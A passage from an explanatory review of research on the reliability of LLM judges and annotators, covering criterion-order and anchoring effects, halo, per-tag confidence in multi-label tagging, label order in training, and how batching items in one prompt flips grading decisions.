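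*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer OpenAI models. Four models scored one description of a new business on ten criteria, from 0 to 100, 30 times in each of two orders. Changing the order produced statistically significant changes in the scores for all ten criteria with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, five with GPT-5, and four with GPT-5-mini.

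The shifts were also smaller in the newer models. Camuffo and colleagues measured them with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores from one order would have to move to match those from the other. Averaged over the ten criteria, this distance was about 7 points for the two GPT-4o models and about 2 points for the two GPT-5 models. Random variation would produce some distance even if order had no effect.

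Camuffo and colleagues ran GPT-5 as a reasoning model, so it could have worked out all its scores before writing any down, but the scores on half of the criteria still changed with the order of the criteria. Reasoning may explain why the effect was smaller than in GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways. The experiment used only one business description and two orders, so it can't show how much smaller the effect is in newer models generally.

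### When the earlier score comes from outside

None of these experiments changes an earlier score while keeping the order fixed. This is easier when the experimenter supplies the score and can choose it at random. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment with people. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

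Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eight LLM judges and 20 fixed texts, which included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. In each evaluation, a judge gave one text a single score from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt gave no history. In the second, it described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score, which was a random number between 0 and 3.99 and so always a fail. In the third, it mentioned only the revision. The three conditions came to 192,000 attempted evaluations.

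The history with a prior score lowered the new scores from seven of the eight judges. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's evaluations that ended in a pass fell by 22 percentage points.

The prior score did not cause all of this. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and a prior score. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summary, however, raising the prior score by one point raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test a prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score, so they can't say how much of the drop the score itself caused.

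*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) includes matched controls, though it tests decision models, a specialised alternative to LLM judges. Feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration. The controls indicate that the main shifts came from what such cues favoured, not from the presence of extra text.

Telling the judge to ignore the history did not reduce the effect. On the same summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The warning helped in a different task, in which GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for prohibited content and the prompt supplied a wrong label. Without the warning, 17 of the 167 messages that it had labelled correctly with no history switched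 to the wrong label, compared with 7 of 163 with the warning.

A score that the judge wrote itself differs from these supplied scores. A judge's own score for coherence contains information about the text and may reasonably influence its score for relevance, but a random prior score contains none, so any change it causes is a mistake. The supplied score was also supposed to be an earlier verdict on the whole text, whereas the judge's own score concerns another criterion. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

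The drop of 0.41 points therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can react to an earlier verdict unrelated to the text, but it does not estimate how much the model's own score for one criterion affects its score for the next. Measuring this effect would require replacing the first score in the model's answer with another number and letting the model continue, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No". Neither Stureborg and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did this.

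### Halo without an earlier score

The halo effect can occur without a list of scores. Camuffo and colleagues added a sentence to a prompt about business models, saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one of them. A famous backer raised the rating by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with an unknown one.

A judge can also confuse criteria when it scores them in separate prompts. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score SummEval summaries on one criterion at a time. For most pairs of criteria, its scores were still much more strongly correlated than the human scores. In some cases, its scores for one criterion matched human ratings of another criterion better than human ratings of the same one. Its explanations also mentioned qualities other than the one it was told to score.

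Hu and colleagues then damaged texts in 18 specific ways, each aimed at one quality. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower the score for grammar but not for factual accuracy. GPT-4 confused the criteria here too, and earlier scores can't explain the confusion because each prompt asked for only one score. Some of the correlation that Stureborg and colleagues found may therefore come from the same confusion, although they used a different prompt and GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.

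High correlations are common when a judge writes its scores for several criteria in one generation. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. But a correct answer is often complete too, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the similarity between scores comes from the answers themselves.

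Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from the effect of essay quality. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills, giving all five scores in one answer. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. Sunkavalli subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and measured how strongly the differences correlated between skills. Any remaining correlation suggests halo. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

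People may show as much halo as models. Sunkavalli compared model judges with trained human raters on the same criteria, using two sets of English essays. The median for the judges was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. However, these results depend heavily on how one fits the statistical model. When Sunkavalli fitted it to the human scores alone, the same raters had values between 0 and 0.26. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, but it is still a good reason not to conclude from the figures of 0.979 and 0.315 that models generally show more halo than people.

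In six of the cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16. Earlier scores cannot explain the remaining 0.16. The drop might come from removing those scores, but it might also come from removing the descriptions of the other skills from the prompt.

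## Tags in a multi-label list and the confidence in each

In multi-label tagging, a text can have one correct tag, several or none. A story about a vaccination law might need both "public health" and "government policy", whereas single-label classification would allow only one of them. The set of possible tags can be very large. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses one collection with 103 news topics, with an average of about three per story, and another with 8,930 medical codes, with an average of about 16 per note.

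A model can give a yes or no for every tag, or it can list only the tags that apply. With thousands of tags, only the list is practical. But a list makes the model's probabilities hard to interpret, because at each place in the list, a higher probability for one tag leaves less for the others.

### How true tags compete

A language model first gives every possible next token a score z, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

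p(token i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + …)

The softmax gives the probability that the model writes a tag next, not the probability that the tag applies. These probabilities add up to one. Suppose "public health" and "government policy" have equal scores and everything else scores far lower. Each tag then has a probability of about 0.5, whether both clearly apply or only one does and it is unclear which. If "public health" leads by five points, the probabilities are about 0.993 and 0.007, although "government policy" may be just as true. Only the differences between scores matter, so a text that fits every tag well can produce the same probabilities as one that fits every tag badly.

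If the model answers yes or no for each tag, this problem disappears, because "yes" then competes only with "no", and those two answers do exclude each other.

The same competition occurs when a question has several correct answers and the model gives only one. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. In a typical question, the model had to name one person who had received a certain award between two given years. When a question had more correct answers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was right more often, but its confidence was lower. Confidence here means the extent to which the model's repeated answers to the same question agree.

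| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong, so 90% are correct, but the model's confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3. When questions had six correct answers instead of one, confidence fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model and 5.6 points for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues think the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and so spreads its probability over more of them.

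This is not an order effect, because the model writes a single answer and no earlier judgments can influence it. To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the different answers the model gives. On a mix of all four question types, a correct answer then had higher confidence than a wrong one 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for consistency. But the sum measures how likely the model is to give some correct answer, and someone tagging news stories needs a separate confidence for each tag.

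### One tag at a time

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability of every tag while a model wrote its list. They used four datasets. SemEval has tweets with 11 possible emotions. GoEmotions has Reddit comments with 27 possible emotions, which the researchers merged into seven groups. MFRC, also from Reddit, has six moral themes, such as care and loyalty. Boxes is a puzzle with a definite answer. The model follows objects as they move between boxes, then lists what a box contains.

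Ma and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using base versions, instruction-tuned versions and versions they had trained further on each task. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model answered with a short JSON list. Each time the model was about to write a tag, Ma and colleagues recorded the probability of each tag's first token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

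In the larger and further-trained models, one tag usually had a probability close to 1 and the rest were close to 0. (In the 8B base model, the top tag typically had a probability of only about 0.4 on SemEval.) After the model wrote that tag, another tag became just as probable, even though its probability had usually been near 0 one step earlier. A low probability at the first step is therefore weak evidence that the model will leave a tag out.

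The second-ranked tag at one step was also a poor predictor of the next tag. When the model continued its list, it wrote a tag other than the second-ranked one in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval, depending on the model, and in 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions. When the second-ranked tag didn't come next, it never appeared at all in at least 78% of cases on SemEval and 91% on GoEmotions.

The second tag can differ from the runner-up at the first step without the model being inconsistent. The first-step ranking is a ranking of candidates for the first tag, so the runner-up may be an alternative to that tag instead of an addition to it. If a tweet could be sincere or sarcastic, for example, "joy" and "anger" might be the two leading candidates, but once the model has written "joy", "optimism" fits better than "anger".

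Ma and colleagues found no clear sign in the tag probabilities of when a list would end. The probabilities looked much the same before the last tag as before earlier ones, and on SemEval, the second most probable tag in some models had a higher probability when the model was about to stop. However, these probabilities cover only the tags. In a JSON list, the model commits to continuing or stopping just after a tag, when it writes a comma or a closing bracket, so the sign could be in the probabilities at that point instead.

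The model also wrote several tags more often when more of the examples in the prompt had several. Changing the examples in a tagging prompt may therefore change how many tags each text gets, even if the tag definitions stay the same.

To test whether the model had already chosen the rest of the list when it wrote the first tag, Ma and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the model's tags from its internal state at that point. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted tags that are correct with the share of correct tags that the probe finds (1 is perfect). For Llama 70B Instruct on GoEmotions, F1 was 0.86 for all tags but 0.44 for tags after the first, which supports their conclusion that the model chooses tags one by one. On SemEval, though, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76, so the internal state already contained a good deal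 of information about the later tags. Lists with several tags are common in SemEval, which may make later tags easier to predict.

### Lower accuracy later in the list

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the second tag in a list was less accurate than the first. They interpret this as the model writing the tag it is most confident in first, which may explain the drop in accuracy without any effect of the first tag on the second.

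Suppose a judge assesses two tags independently and gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. If these probabilities are accurate and the judge always writes the more probable tag first, the first tag will be right 90% of the time and the second 60%, even though the first has no influence on the second. The less probable tag would still be right 60% of the time if the judge wrote it first.

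Finding an order effect requires comparing the same tag in different slots. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model chose the order, so each tag's position depended on the model's confidence in it. The same problem affects any log of tags that a model has listed freely. A drop in accuracy from the first tag to the fifth therefore does not by itself justify reshuffling the tags.

Some evidence suggests that models use the tags they have already written. Attention weights show how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. When the 8B models wrote a second or later tag, an average token in the list so far had roughly ten times the weight of an average token in the input. The input still received about 80% of the total weight because it is much longer. High attention to a tag also doesn't show how much the tag changes the next one, or in which direction.

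In *MoVa* (2025), a model judges one moral theme per call, with its predictions for the other four themes included in the prompt. The results were stable when the order of the themes changed. This suggests that the order in which the model reads the themes has little effect, but the model didn't write the themes in one list, so the result doesn't show whether writing order matters.

### Getting a confidence for each tag

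Ma and colleagues compared several ways of getting a probability for every tag, including tags the model leaves out. Their target was the share of human annotators who chose each tag. If two of three annotators chose "joy", the target confidence was 0.67.

The first approach uses only the step at which the model begins its first tag. Ma and colleagues subtracted the score of "none" from a tag's score and converted the difference d into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A tag that scores three points above "none" gets a probability of 0.95. Unlike softmax probabilities, the tags' probabilities don't have to add up to one.

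A simpler approach, hard predictions, gives the tags in the list a confidence of almost 1 and all others almost 0. Ma and colleagues also asked about each tag separately, which takes seven calls for seven tags. The model had to answer "reasonable" or "unreasonable" because, with "yes" or "no", it sometimes rejected a suitable tag when another one fitted better.

The maximum over steps is the highest probability a tag reaches anywhere in the list. If "surprise" has a probability of 0.02 at the first step and 0.90 at the second, its confidence is 0.90. Ma and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct tags. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller model that outputs a separate probability for each tag.

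The table gives the results for Llama 70B Instruct on GoEmotions. The likelihood penalty (negative log-likelihood) is large for confident mistakes. If a tag applies, the penalty is 0.1 for a confidence of 0.9 and 6.9 for a confidence of 0.001. The distance is the gap between the model's probability for a tag and the share of annotators who chose it, summed over the seven tags.

| Method | Likelihood penalty (lower is better) | Distance (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
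|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with "none" | 23.93 | 4.71 | 0.27 |
| Hard predictions | 24.11 | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| One question per tag | 3.60 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Maximum over steps | 4.04 | 1.27 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 2.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The first-step method did badly on all three measures. A distance of 4.71 out of a possible 7 means many tags were given too high a confidence. One likely reason is that "none" scores very low for an emotional comment, so almost any emotion scores higher.

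Without training, the best results came from asking a separate question for each tag and from taking the maximum over steps. The maximum over steps had the higher F1 on MFRC (0.63 to 0.51), while separate questions did better on GoEmotions (0.43 to 0.39). Each test set had only 200 texts, so the GoEmotions gap could be chance.

The best method by likelihood is sometimes not the best by F1. The linear probe had the lowest penalty, but BERT had a higher F1. Hard predictions and the maximum over steps had the same F1, but the penalty was six times as high for hard predictions because all their mistakes are confident. With the maximum over steps, the 8B Llama model had a lower penalty than the 70B model (3.00 against 4.04) but also a lower F1 (0.34 against 0.39). The 70B model also came closer to the annotators' shares (a distance of 1.27 against 1.44), so its higher penalty probably comes from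 more confident mistakes.

A low penalty can also come from probabilities that are useless for tagging. Ma and colleagues warn that a constant such as 0.1 for every tag often does very well, because most tags don't apply to most texts. On a text with one correct tag out of seven, the penalty for this constant is 2.9, which is lower than the average penalty for asking one question per tag. But every tag gets the same probability on every text, so the probabilities can't be used to choose between tags. This is a reason to check F1 as well as the penalty.

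The maximum over steps is still a conditional confidence. The 0.90 for "surprise" is its probability after the model has written "joy", and it could differ after "fear". Someone who sorts tags by this number compares probabilities that follow different earlier tags.

Henning and colleagues tested two other ways to measure confidence in each tag, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The first was the probability of the tag's first token in the list. The second was to ask the model, after it had written the list, to rate its confidence in each tag from 0 to 1. The list stayed in the conversation, so earlier tags could influence these ratings too. Neither method gives a confidence for tags that the model left out.

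Llama chose news topics almost as well as the best fine-tuned BERT model when its prompt included similar stories that were already tagged (F1 of 0.87 versus 0.88). Without these examples, its F1 was 0.61. Even with them, its confidence was less well calibrated than BERT's. In a well-calibrated model, tags with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Henning and colleagues call the calibration of language models in multi-label tagging an open challenge.

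Henning and colleagues also explain how a standard check can miss the problem. Suppose a judge always gives two tags a confidence of 0.7, but one applies 90% of the time and the other 50%. Across both tags, 70% apply, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated although both confidences are wrong. They therefore check each tag separately. They also give the cases where the model assigns the tag the same total weight as the cases where it doesn't, because the many easy rejections would otherwise hide errors in the tags it assigns.

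### Averaging over the lists a model might have written

Marginal confidence removes the dependence on one particular set of earlier tags. It is the total probability of all the lists that contain a tag:

P(tag | text) = sum of P(list | text) over all lists that contain the tag

There are far too many possible lists to add up their probabilities directly. The simplest way to estimate a tag's marginal confidence is to have the model write many lists for the same text, sampling from its own probabilities, and calculate the fraction that contain the tag. If the true marginal confidence is 0.60, 100 lists give an estimate with a standard error of 0.049, and about one estimate in twenty would be off by more than 0.10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many lists.

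If the program can read the model's probabilities, it can get a more precise estimate from the same lists by averaging the probability of a yes for tag B after each sampled set of earlier answers, instead of counting yeses. The judge in the two-tag example gives B a probability of 0.8 after accepting tag A and 0.3 after rejecting it. With 100 lists from that judge, averaging cuts the standard error from 0.049 to 0.024, so averaging over 25 lists is as precise as counting over 100. *Deep Dependency Networks and Advanced Inference Schemes for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) uses a similar average to tag videos, but each probability there depends on all the other labels, not just the earlier ones.

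If the answer lists only the tags that apply, B can appear in any position. For each sampled list, the program adds up B's probability at every step through the one where B appears, or through the end of the list if it never does, and then averages the totals. A single total can exceed 1, but the average approaches the marginal confidence as more lists are sampled. This is not guaranteed if the program uses B's highest probability in each list instead of the total.

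Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, searched through likely lists instead of sampling them. They worked mainly with Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe and then lists codes for the types of harm, such as "S1, S3". At each step, their program follows the most probable tokens that together cover about 99% of the probability. It multiplies the token probabilities along each path and adds the product to the total for the code at the end of the path. It drops paths with a probability below one in ten million and limits path length.

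Praharaj and Kasundra compared this marginal confidence with the conditional confidence from a single list, and with a joint probability that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including the code. The joint probability is a flawed confidence score because it is lower for later codes even when the model is equally confident in each one. If the model gives each of three codes a probability of 0.9 when it writes them, the joint probability for the third is at most 0.73.

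With Llama Guard 3, switching from conditional to marginal confidence raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.77 on about 2,300 artificial examples. AUROC, which measures how reliably correct tags get a higher confidence than incorrect ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On BeaverTails, an existing collection of harmful and harmless texts, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.81. Part of this improvement probably comes from having a confidence for every tag. A single list provides none for the tags the model left out, even those it nearly included.

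Praharaj and Kasundra acknowledge that the search is only approximate and may be too slow for real-time use. Sampling is expensive too. In Pipal and colleagues' example, sampling each combined prompt 100 times would turn 4,000 calls back into 400,000 generations, each with a long list of answers. (The system can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all its samples, so the bill needn't grow a hundredfold.)

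A tag's marginal confidence can still depend on the order of the tags, because it averages over earlier answers in only one order. Tag B, for example, had a marginal confidence of 0.60 in one order and 0.45 in the other. Sampling also adds little when a model is nearly certain at every step, as Kang's was.

### The order of labels in training

Training data has to list a set of tags in some order. Madaan and colleagues tried to find good orders automatically. Their method finds pairs of labels that often occur together and puts the better predictor of the two first. If "home game" almost always comes with "event", but most events are not home games, "home game" goes first. Other pairs can go in either order, and the method trains the model on several orders that follow these rules. It also puts the number of labels at the start of the answer.

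With BART, a small language model from 2019, this raised F1 on GoEmotions from 23.4 to 30.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Much of the gain came from writing the number of labels first. F1 was 27.5 with the number and random orders, and 23.3 with the chosen orders and no number. Reversing the chosen orders lowered F1 by an average of 12% across three datasets. Madaan and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without any training. Changing only the order of the labels in the prompt's 24 examples raised F1 from 34 to 39.5 on a task that assigns types to people and things.

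Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, trained models on all 24 possible orders of four labels and measured the share of correct decisions. In their main dataset, the models judged whether online comments were toxic, obscene, insulting or hateful towards a group. Each answer contained a decision on all four labels, so the model didn't have to choose when to stop.

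| Model | Default order | Best of 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.87% | 74.26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.24% | 78.85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.65% | 77.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.22% | 85.81% |
| GPT-2 | 88.02% | 88.63% |

The gap of 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B is the largest, and the other models gained between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Qwen's best order differs from the default only in putting "obscene" before "toxic", which is a surprisingly small change for a gap of that size. On two other datasets, GPT-2 gained about 0.2 points.

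The best of 24 results will also look good partly by luck. If order made no difference and the results varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still be about two points above the average. Chance variation of this size could explain most of the smaller gaps, but probably not the 6.4-point gap. The newer models also may not have finished learning the task. GPT-2, from 2019, was more accurate than all of them, and Yang and colleagues trained it with a learning rate a hundred times higher. Some of the gaps may therefore show which orders a model learns faster rather than which work better once it is fully trained.

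Yang and colleagues propose choosing the order by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The label that shares the most information with the text goes first. This order gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 71.96% and averaged 83.4% over all the English tests, compared with 82.3% for the default order. If no two comments are identical, their formula depends only on how evenly a label divides into yes and no, so it may measure less about the text than its name suggests. The best order also differed between models.

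Yang and colleagues trained a new model for each order, as Do and colleagues did with their essay scorer, so these results don't show how changing the order in the prompt would affect a model that is already trained.

In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did change the earlier part of a trained model's answer, though with lists of facts instead of tags. They asked models for complete sets, such as the states of Germany, which people usually list alphabetically, or the Formula 1 world champions, which people usually list by date. They wrote the beginning of each answer themselves and let the model continue.

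For sets of more than 50 items, Gemma-3-12B had an F1 of 82.6 when its answer began with the usual first item, 72.8 when it began with a random item, and 48.2 when it began with several items in random order. All the inserted items were correct. The drop from 82.6 to 72.8 shows that a correct but unusual first item can make the rest of a list worse. Part of the further drop to 48.2 could come from the longer beginning, because no condition began with several items in the usual order.

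Some Formula 1 champions that the model left out had ranked high among the possible next names, but never first, so the model never wrote them. A list could lose a tag in the same way. Schrader and colleagues suspect that the models learned the usual order of such sets from their training texts, where the sets mostly appear in that order. Most tags have no usual order, but codes like Llama Guard's S1, S2 and S3 do. A model that has already written S9 might be less likely to go back and add S2, though Schrader and colleagues didn't test this.

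## Many unrelated items graded in one prompt

Unlike tags for one story, a student's mark shouldn't depend on the other students' answers. It also shouldn't depend on where the answer appears in the prompt or where its verdict appears in the list.

Xie and Alanwar give an example of a verdict that fails this test. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer is "The optimum condition is within the range of tolerance." One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which a human grader marked correct. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B graded this answer alone and in three random batches of 25.

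| Condition | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | correct | 0.97 |
| Alone, keys renamed | correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A | partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, keys renamed | partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch B | partially correct | 0.85 |
| Batch C | correct | 1.00 |

The keys are labels, such as "c0", that match each verdict in the JSON answer to its item. In batch A, neither new keys nor a new instruction changed the verdict, so those two checks would have made it look reliable. The probabilities don't show that it is unreliable either, because the model gave "partially correct" in batch A as high a probability as it gave "correct" in batch C.

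### Regrouping 2,000 items

To find out how common this is, Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social media comments on a five-level scale, marked short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and guessed the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. Xie and Alanwar turned each verdict into a yes-or-no decision: whether a comment reaches at least the level of insults or harassment aimed at a person, whether an answer is fully correct, and whether a review has four stars or more. The prompts for the science answers and the reviews included a line about judging each item on its own.

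Each model judged every item alone and in three random groupings into batches of 25. The flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions, such as two of these groupings. The models used greedy decoding, which rules out flips from random sampling, but trivial changes to the prompt or computation might still cause some. To measure these flips, Xie and Alanwar renamed the keys, reworded the instruction, and reran the same prompts one at a time instead of several together, which changes the rounding errors. The table compares the flip rate between two groupings with the largest flip rate from any of these changes.

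| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: trivial change | Answers: new batches | Answers: trivial change | Stars: new batches | Stars: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
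| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

For harm and science answers, new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the largest trivial change. Rounding errors alone changed 0.5% to 2.1%.

Star ratings were much more stable. New batches still changed the number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews, but about four in five of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star line. Few reviews were close to that line because it is usually obvious whether the customer was happy. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum for the excess over trivial changes. All five models reached it on science answers, but none did on star ratings, so Xie and Alanwar limit their general claim to ambiguous judgments.

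Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, had flip rates of 5.9% to 14.6% on harm and science answers, which was 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the largest trivial change. Larger size lowered the flip rate in some cases but not reliably. Gemma-4-31B changed 5.9% of its decisions on science answers, compared with 10.7% for the small Gemma model. Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% on harm, almost as many as Qwen3-8B.

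Sending only the uncertain items to a person would miss many of the flips. Xie and Alanwar counted an item as certain if the model, judging it alone, gave one of the two decisions a probability of at least 0.9. On harm and science answers, 14% to 38% of the uncertain items flipped between groupings, but so did 6% to 21% of the certain ones. In one case, only 2.4% of the items were uncertain, so even if 38% of those had flipped, they would have contributed less than one percentage point to a flip rate above 10%.

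Smaller batches don't help much either. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of the model's decisions differed from those it made when it judged each item alone. With fifty items, 12% to 23% differed.

### Order, slot and neighbours

A new random batch changes which 24 neighbours an item has, their order, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar built batches that changed only some of these to separate their effects. The table shows the flip rates for Qwen3-8B on harm.

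| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order of the neighbours and slot | 12.8% |
| Order of the neighbours and which neighbours | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.9% |

Reshuffling the same 25 comments gives 12.8%, so having different neighbours accounts for 2.1 points. Keeping a comment in its slot but replacing and reordering its neighbours gives 13.0%, so the slot accounts for 1.9 points. The order of the neighbours accounts for about 10.3 points, after a correction explained below. This leaves 0.6 points for the interaction between slot and neighbours, meaning that the same neighbours can affect a comment differently in a different slot.

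The correction is necessary because Xie and Alanwar measured the effect of the neighbours' order in only five of the 25 slots, including the first, where the effect is unusually small. Across the five small models, reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and between 9.9% and 11.8% in each of the other four. In a real batch, only one item in 25 comes first, so the first slot should count for less than a fifth of the average.

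The first verdict may be more stable because the other items' texts can influence it, but there are no earlier verdicts to do so. It may also be more stable because a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of the first item can't depend on the items that follow. Those items can affect the first verdict only when the model writes it. Comparing slots doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

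Across the five models and two tasks, the order of the neighbours accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips. Which neighbours an item had accounted for at most 14%. That part is small, but reshuffling a batch can't remove it because the neighbours stay the same. (Majority votes over nine orders of each batch still left more than half of the flips.)

### Small shifts and many flips

Small changes in the model's assessment of each item can produce flip rates this high. Suppose the model has an underlying score for every comment and flags those above a threshold. The batch shifts each score slightly up or down, and a decision flips only if the shift moves the score across the threshold. If the typical shift is twice as large, about twice as many comments are close enough to the threshold to cross it. The flip rate is therefore roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the shifts, or the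 square root of their variance.

Xie and Alanwar derive an exact formula for scores with a normal distribution. Let D be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the context, meaning the neighbours, their order and the slot. If the threshold is at the median, so that the model flags half of the comments, then

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

The flip rate is arccos(1 − D)/π, which is 4.5% when D = 0.01 and 14.4% when D = 0.10. Ten times as much variance produces only about three times as many flips, but even 1% of the variance is enough to change about one decision in 22.

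This also means that each cause's share depends on whether one counts flips or variance. For Qwen3-8B on harm, the order of the neighbours accounts for 52% of the variance from context. Changing only the order produces about 69% as many flips as changing everything, close to the 72% expected from the square root of 0.52. Across all models and both tasks, order accounts for 42% to 69% of this variance, slot for 9% to 32%, and which neighbours an item has for 1% to 25%. The last range is imprecise, and a follow-up with nine orders of each batch narrowed it to 11% to 22%.

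The threshold model simplifies by assuming that the context affects every item equally strongly. It still predicted results that Xie and Alanwar hadn't used to fit it. Between 24.5% and 49.9% of items got both decisions at least once in six batches, depending on the language model and task, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

### Why accuracy barely changes

Xie and Alanwar compared the models' ratings with human labels using AUROC. For the harm task, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Batching changed the five small models' AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 on harm and science answers. Most people checking a new setup would accept a change this size.

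Context effects can change many decisions with little loss of AUROC. This is partly because the loss is roughly proportional to the variance that context contributes to the scores, while the share of decisions that change is roughly proportional to the square root of that variance. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.80 before any context effects, there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, and the threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. If context contributes 1% of the variance within each group, AUROC falls to 0.799, but 3.8% of decisions differ when the same comments are graded in two different batches. If it contributes 10%, AUROC falls to 0.788 and about 12% of decisions differ.

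AUROC also depends only on how the items rank, so it may not reflect a change that affects all of them. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time but only 31% in batches, yet its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

Ordinary accuracy can hide changes too. Two sets of decisions on the same items differ wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so

flip rate = errors in the first set + errors in the second − 2 × errors in both

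where each term is a share of all items. If a judge gets 20 of 100 items wrong in each of two groupings, the flip rate is 0% when the same 20 are wrong both times and 40% when the errors don't overlap at all. Accuracy is 80% in either case.

By the same formula, batching can change many decisions while lowering accuracy only slightly. If it raises the error rate on a yes-or-no task from 10% to 12%, it may have changed anywhere from 2% to 22% of the decisions.

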